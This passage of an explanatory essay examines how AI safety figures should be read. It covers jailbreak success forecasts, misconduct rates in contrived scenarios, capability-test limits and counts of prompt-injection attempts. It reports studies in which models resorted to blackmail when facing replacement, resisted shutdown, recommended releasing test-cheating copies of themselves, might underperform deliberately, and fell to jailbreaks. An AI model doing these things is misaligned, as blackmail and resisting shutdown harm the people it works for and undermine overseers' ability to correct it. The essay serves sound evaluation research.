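where α comes from the fitted curve and plays the part of *b*.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models and two judges. When they used 100 tries to predict the results of 1,000, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the method that treats unbroken requests as safe. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another with a single try but better by the fifteenth.

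These are good forecasts of a repeatable process, so an attack with a fixed method has measurable probabilities. But α describes the chosen requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if the collection does. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because test designers deliberately include a range of difficulty. Success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts (57.1% with extra safeguards).

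### What a misconduct percentage is a percentage of

Researchers who study misconduct, like attackers, choose inputs for their effect, though with a different aim. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios that put honesty, safety and similar qualities under pressure. The models passed between 42.8% and 90.0% of them. Some scenarios are deliberate attacks that few users would attempt, and some add a further push only if the model has already begun to give way. The best model's 10% failure rate therefore does not mean that it misbehaves in one conversation out of ten.

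Researchers also choose the mix of scenarios. Petrova and Burden included 239 scenarios on manipulation and 75 on resistance to attack, which was a weak point for every family of models. If they had reversed those numbers, the pass rates would probably have been lower even though the models were the same.

The same problem arises in Lynch and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), where models in invented scenarios resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. A headline percentage from such an experiment is the share of runs of one scenario in which the model resorted to blackmail, and the researchers had adjusted the scenarios to elicit such behaviour. That share is a real frequency, but turning it into a rate for companies' ordinary use of AI also requires knowing how often companies create such situations by accident.

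In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) adapted some of these scenarios and added others, so we can see how much a percentage depends on the scenario. They looked for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. The table gives the share of runs with such behaviour in three of their environments. In one, adapted from Lynch and colleagues, the model handles a company's email. In another, a user asks it to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. In the last, the model reviews records of copies of itself cheating on tests, and may recommend releasing those copies anyway.

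| Model | Company email | Urgent purchase | Cheating copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks far worse than GPT-4o in the first column and far better in the last. Neither column gives a general rate of misconduct, and averaging the two columns would only hide the choice of scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some cases in the last environment may come from models misunderstanding the task.

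Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on scheming more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers collected striking anecdotes and seldom asked how often the same signs would appear by chance. They argue that contrived scenarios show that a model can produce a behaviour but reveal little about how common it will be in the real world.

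They also object to comparing models with a standard of perfect behaviour, because random sampling alone will sometimes make a model depart from it. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may do either on different runs. To test whether the subject of shutdown affects this, a researcher could set up the same conflict over something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

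### Measuring effects instead of rates

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, designed their study partly in response to this criticism. They ran 23 models in 11 environments, 628,653 times in all, and varied 12 features of the situation independently. Six features were strategic, meaning they should affect the behavior of a model that plans ahead to achieve its aims: a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and people's wishes, a threat to the model, human review of its actions, whether misconduct would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included instructions to avoid misconduct or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

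For each model and environment, they assumed that the probability of unsanctioned behaviour was

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)))

where *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the settings of the 12 features, *b* is a baseline and each *c* is the effect of one feature. The formula resembles softmax with two options. Each effect adds to the exponent, and so multiplies the odds, which are the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. A feature that doubles the odds raises a probability from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is much larger than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

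Changing the mix of situations can change the overall rate of misbehaviour without changing how much a goal conflict multiplies the odds. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs with a goal conflict and 5% of runs without one. If three quarters of the runs contain a conflict, the overall rate is 16.25%. If a tenth of them do, it is 6.5%. The conflict multiplies the odds by 4.75 in both cases. In the actual study, 75% of runs had a conflict and half had a threat of replacement, because the team expected these to produce more misconduct. The overall share of unsanctioned behaviour, 21%, therefore reflects the team's choices as well as the models. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution".

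Comparisons also help to explain a behaviour. If a model resists shutdown in a carefully designed scenario, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be one of many that could get it to do almost anything. A researcher can begin to tell these apart by removing the threat of shutdown and changing nothing else. If the model still behaves the same way, the threat did not cause the behaviour.

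The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences, although the scenarios often conveyed this feature more subtly than the others.

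Together, the strategic features explained slightly more than the other features, and their share did not clearly grow or shrink in more capable models. More capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflicts, though possibly for a harmless reason. In the urgent-purchase environment, recent Claude models often held back the email and asked the user to clarify, which may be sensible when people in a company disagree about its direction.

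It is unclear how far these effects carry over to real use. The formula assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other settings. To check its fit, the researchers ran some configurations 30 times so that they could separate out the randomness of sampling. Even a fuller version of the formula explained only about half of the remaining variation on average. Some models also said they suspected a test. In the Claude 4.5 family, a goal conflict made this more likely, so a change intended to bring out misconduct also made the scenario less convincing.

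### Adjusting a scenario until misconduct appears

Models typically never misbehaved in the team's first versions of the environments, so the researchers had to change the environments, sometimes a dozen times, until there was misbehavior to study. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a failure is possible. But anyone who then measures the failure in the same scenario risks what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis.

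For example, suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces shutdown, and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in each. The researcher runs each version ten times. There is an 84% chance that the model will misbehave at least twice in at least one version, an apparent rate of 20% or higher. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat of shutdown, runs it again and finds a rate near 5%. The rate would have fallen just as far if the researcher had changed nothing, but the comparison makes it look as though the threat quadrupled the misconduct.

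Fresh runs of the chosen version would correct this error, but they would not help if the chosen wording really does produce misconduct, but only in combination with the exact text around it. Almost any change might then reduce the rate, even one unrelated to shutdown. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, rather than tuning the environments to one case. They think this makes the comparison between features fairer, but accept that environments adjusted to produce misconduct may still be poor guides to ordinary ones.

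### What a failed capability test leaves open

A model may be able to do something harmful without being inclined to do it. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately examines when agents scheme of their own accord and what allows them to succeed when researchers guide them. A capability test addresses the second question. It checks whether some method, within some budget, gets the model to complete a task such as a cyberattack.

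A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the method tried did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower limits on a model's abilities but not upper limits. They cite an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The 5% was an accurate success rate for the first method, but it understated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

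The token budget can matter as much as the method. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On a set of shorter security tasks, models solved about 8% only after 10 million tokens or more. A tester with a smaller budget would have recorded no successes on any of these tasks. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of success against budget, and treating the last point as a lower limit if the curve is still rising. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so a larger one would have added little.

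If a tester runs a fixed method 300 times on fresh tasks of one kind and never succeeds, the 3/*n* rule implies that the method probably works on at most 1% of such tasks. This limit applies only to that method, and someone may soon publish a better one.

A low success rate is not always reassuring either. An attacker who can tell when a method has worked can keep trying it, even if it works only once in a thousand tries. Code, for example, is easy to check by running it. But if the attacker cannot recognise a correct answer, they have to trust a single draw, and a success rate of 1 in 1,000 is almost useless to them. Test designers make the same distinction when they decide how many answers to accept. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a model submit up to 999 answers in a single run. This is a sensible way to test what a model can achieve with feedback, but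 it gives a poor estimate of how often the model's first answer is right.

Since nobody can try every method, testers have to decide when to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests putting in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would, though it notes that there is no clear boundary. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle for misuse by people, provided that testers are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. Testers may have an advantage if they can retrain the model and attackers cannot. They lose it if the weights are public or stolen, and they may never have it against a government. The standard is also too low if the danger is the model itself, which might use abilities that no human tester brought out, or deliberately do badly on the test.

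### Attackers as a population

Defenders of quantification can argue that deliberate attacks also have a measurable failure rate. Burglars choose houses they expect to get into, yet police forces count burglaries and insurers use the counts to set prices. Similarly, a company could record how many people try to misuse its model each month, how often they try and how often they succeed. These attempts form an input distribution, even though each attacker selects prompts that work, because that selection is part of how this group of users behaves. The share of attempts that succeed is then a failure rate of the kind that Littlewood described.

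Feng and colleagues provide some support for this. They imitated the uneven records a company might collect from its users by varying the number of tries per request from one to about a hundred. Their predictions for 200 tries were still much more accurate than the simpler method's. When they fitted their curve to only 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Observing some attacks can therefore help predict others, as long as the attackers keep using the same methods on similar requests.

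Attackers often copy each other and change methods, so their success rate can shift sharply. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a model each month and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the company counts about ten successes. Then one of them publishes a method that works half the time, and half of the others copy it. The next month brings about 2,500 successes. The company blocks the method, and the count falls back to ten or lower until someone finds another. A yearly average would accurately summarize what happened but would not be close to the count in any single month.

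Burglars learn from one another too, but a burglar who learns to pick one lock still has to visit each house, while a method that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every copy at once. Defenders also respond faster than homeowners, since a company can change every copy in a day. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks growing more sophisticated as defences improve. The success rate therefore depends partly on whether attackers or defenders adapted most recently.

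A long run of failed attacks has the same weakness. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If these had been independent draws from all future attacks, the success rate would probably be below 0.05%. Willison found the result encouraging but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a real improvement in resistance to the tested attacks, but attackers will concentrate on methods the test did not cover.

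Crime statistics also depend on victims noticing the crime. A company can count the attempts that its monitors catch, but the most skilful attackers are the most likely to go undetected, and the company can't see what people do with downloaded weights. For spam or petty fraud, where there are many attackers and most of the harm is eventually discovered, monthly counts can still guide spending on defences if the company updates them often. They provide very little information about one well-funded group that tries once to do something catastrophic.

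In that case, a regulator would learn more from being told how hard people had tried to produce the failure, for example that a team of ten specialists with full access to the model worked for 400 hours without success. The regulator could compare this effort with the resources the group is likely to have. The regulator would need to repeat the comparison whenever a better method became public, even if the model had not changed.
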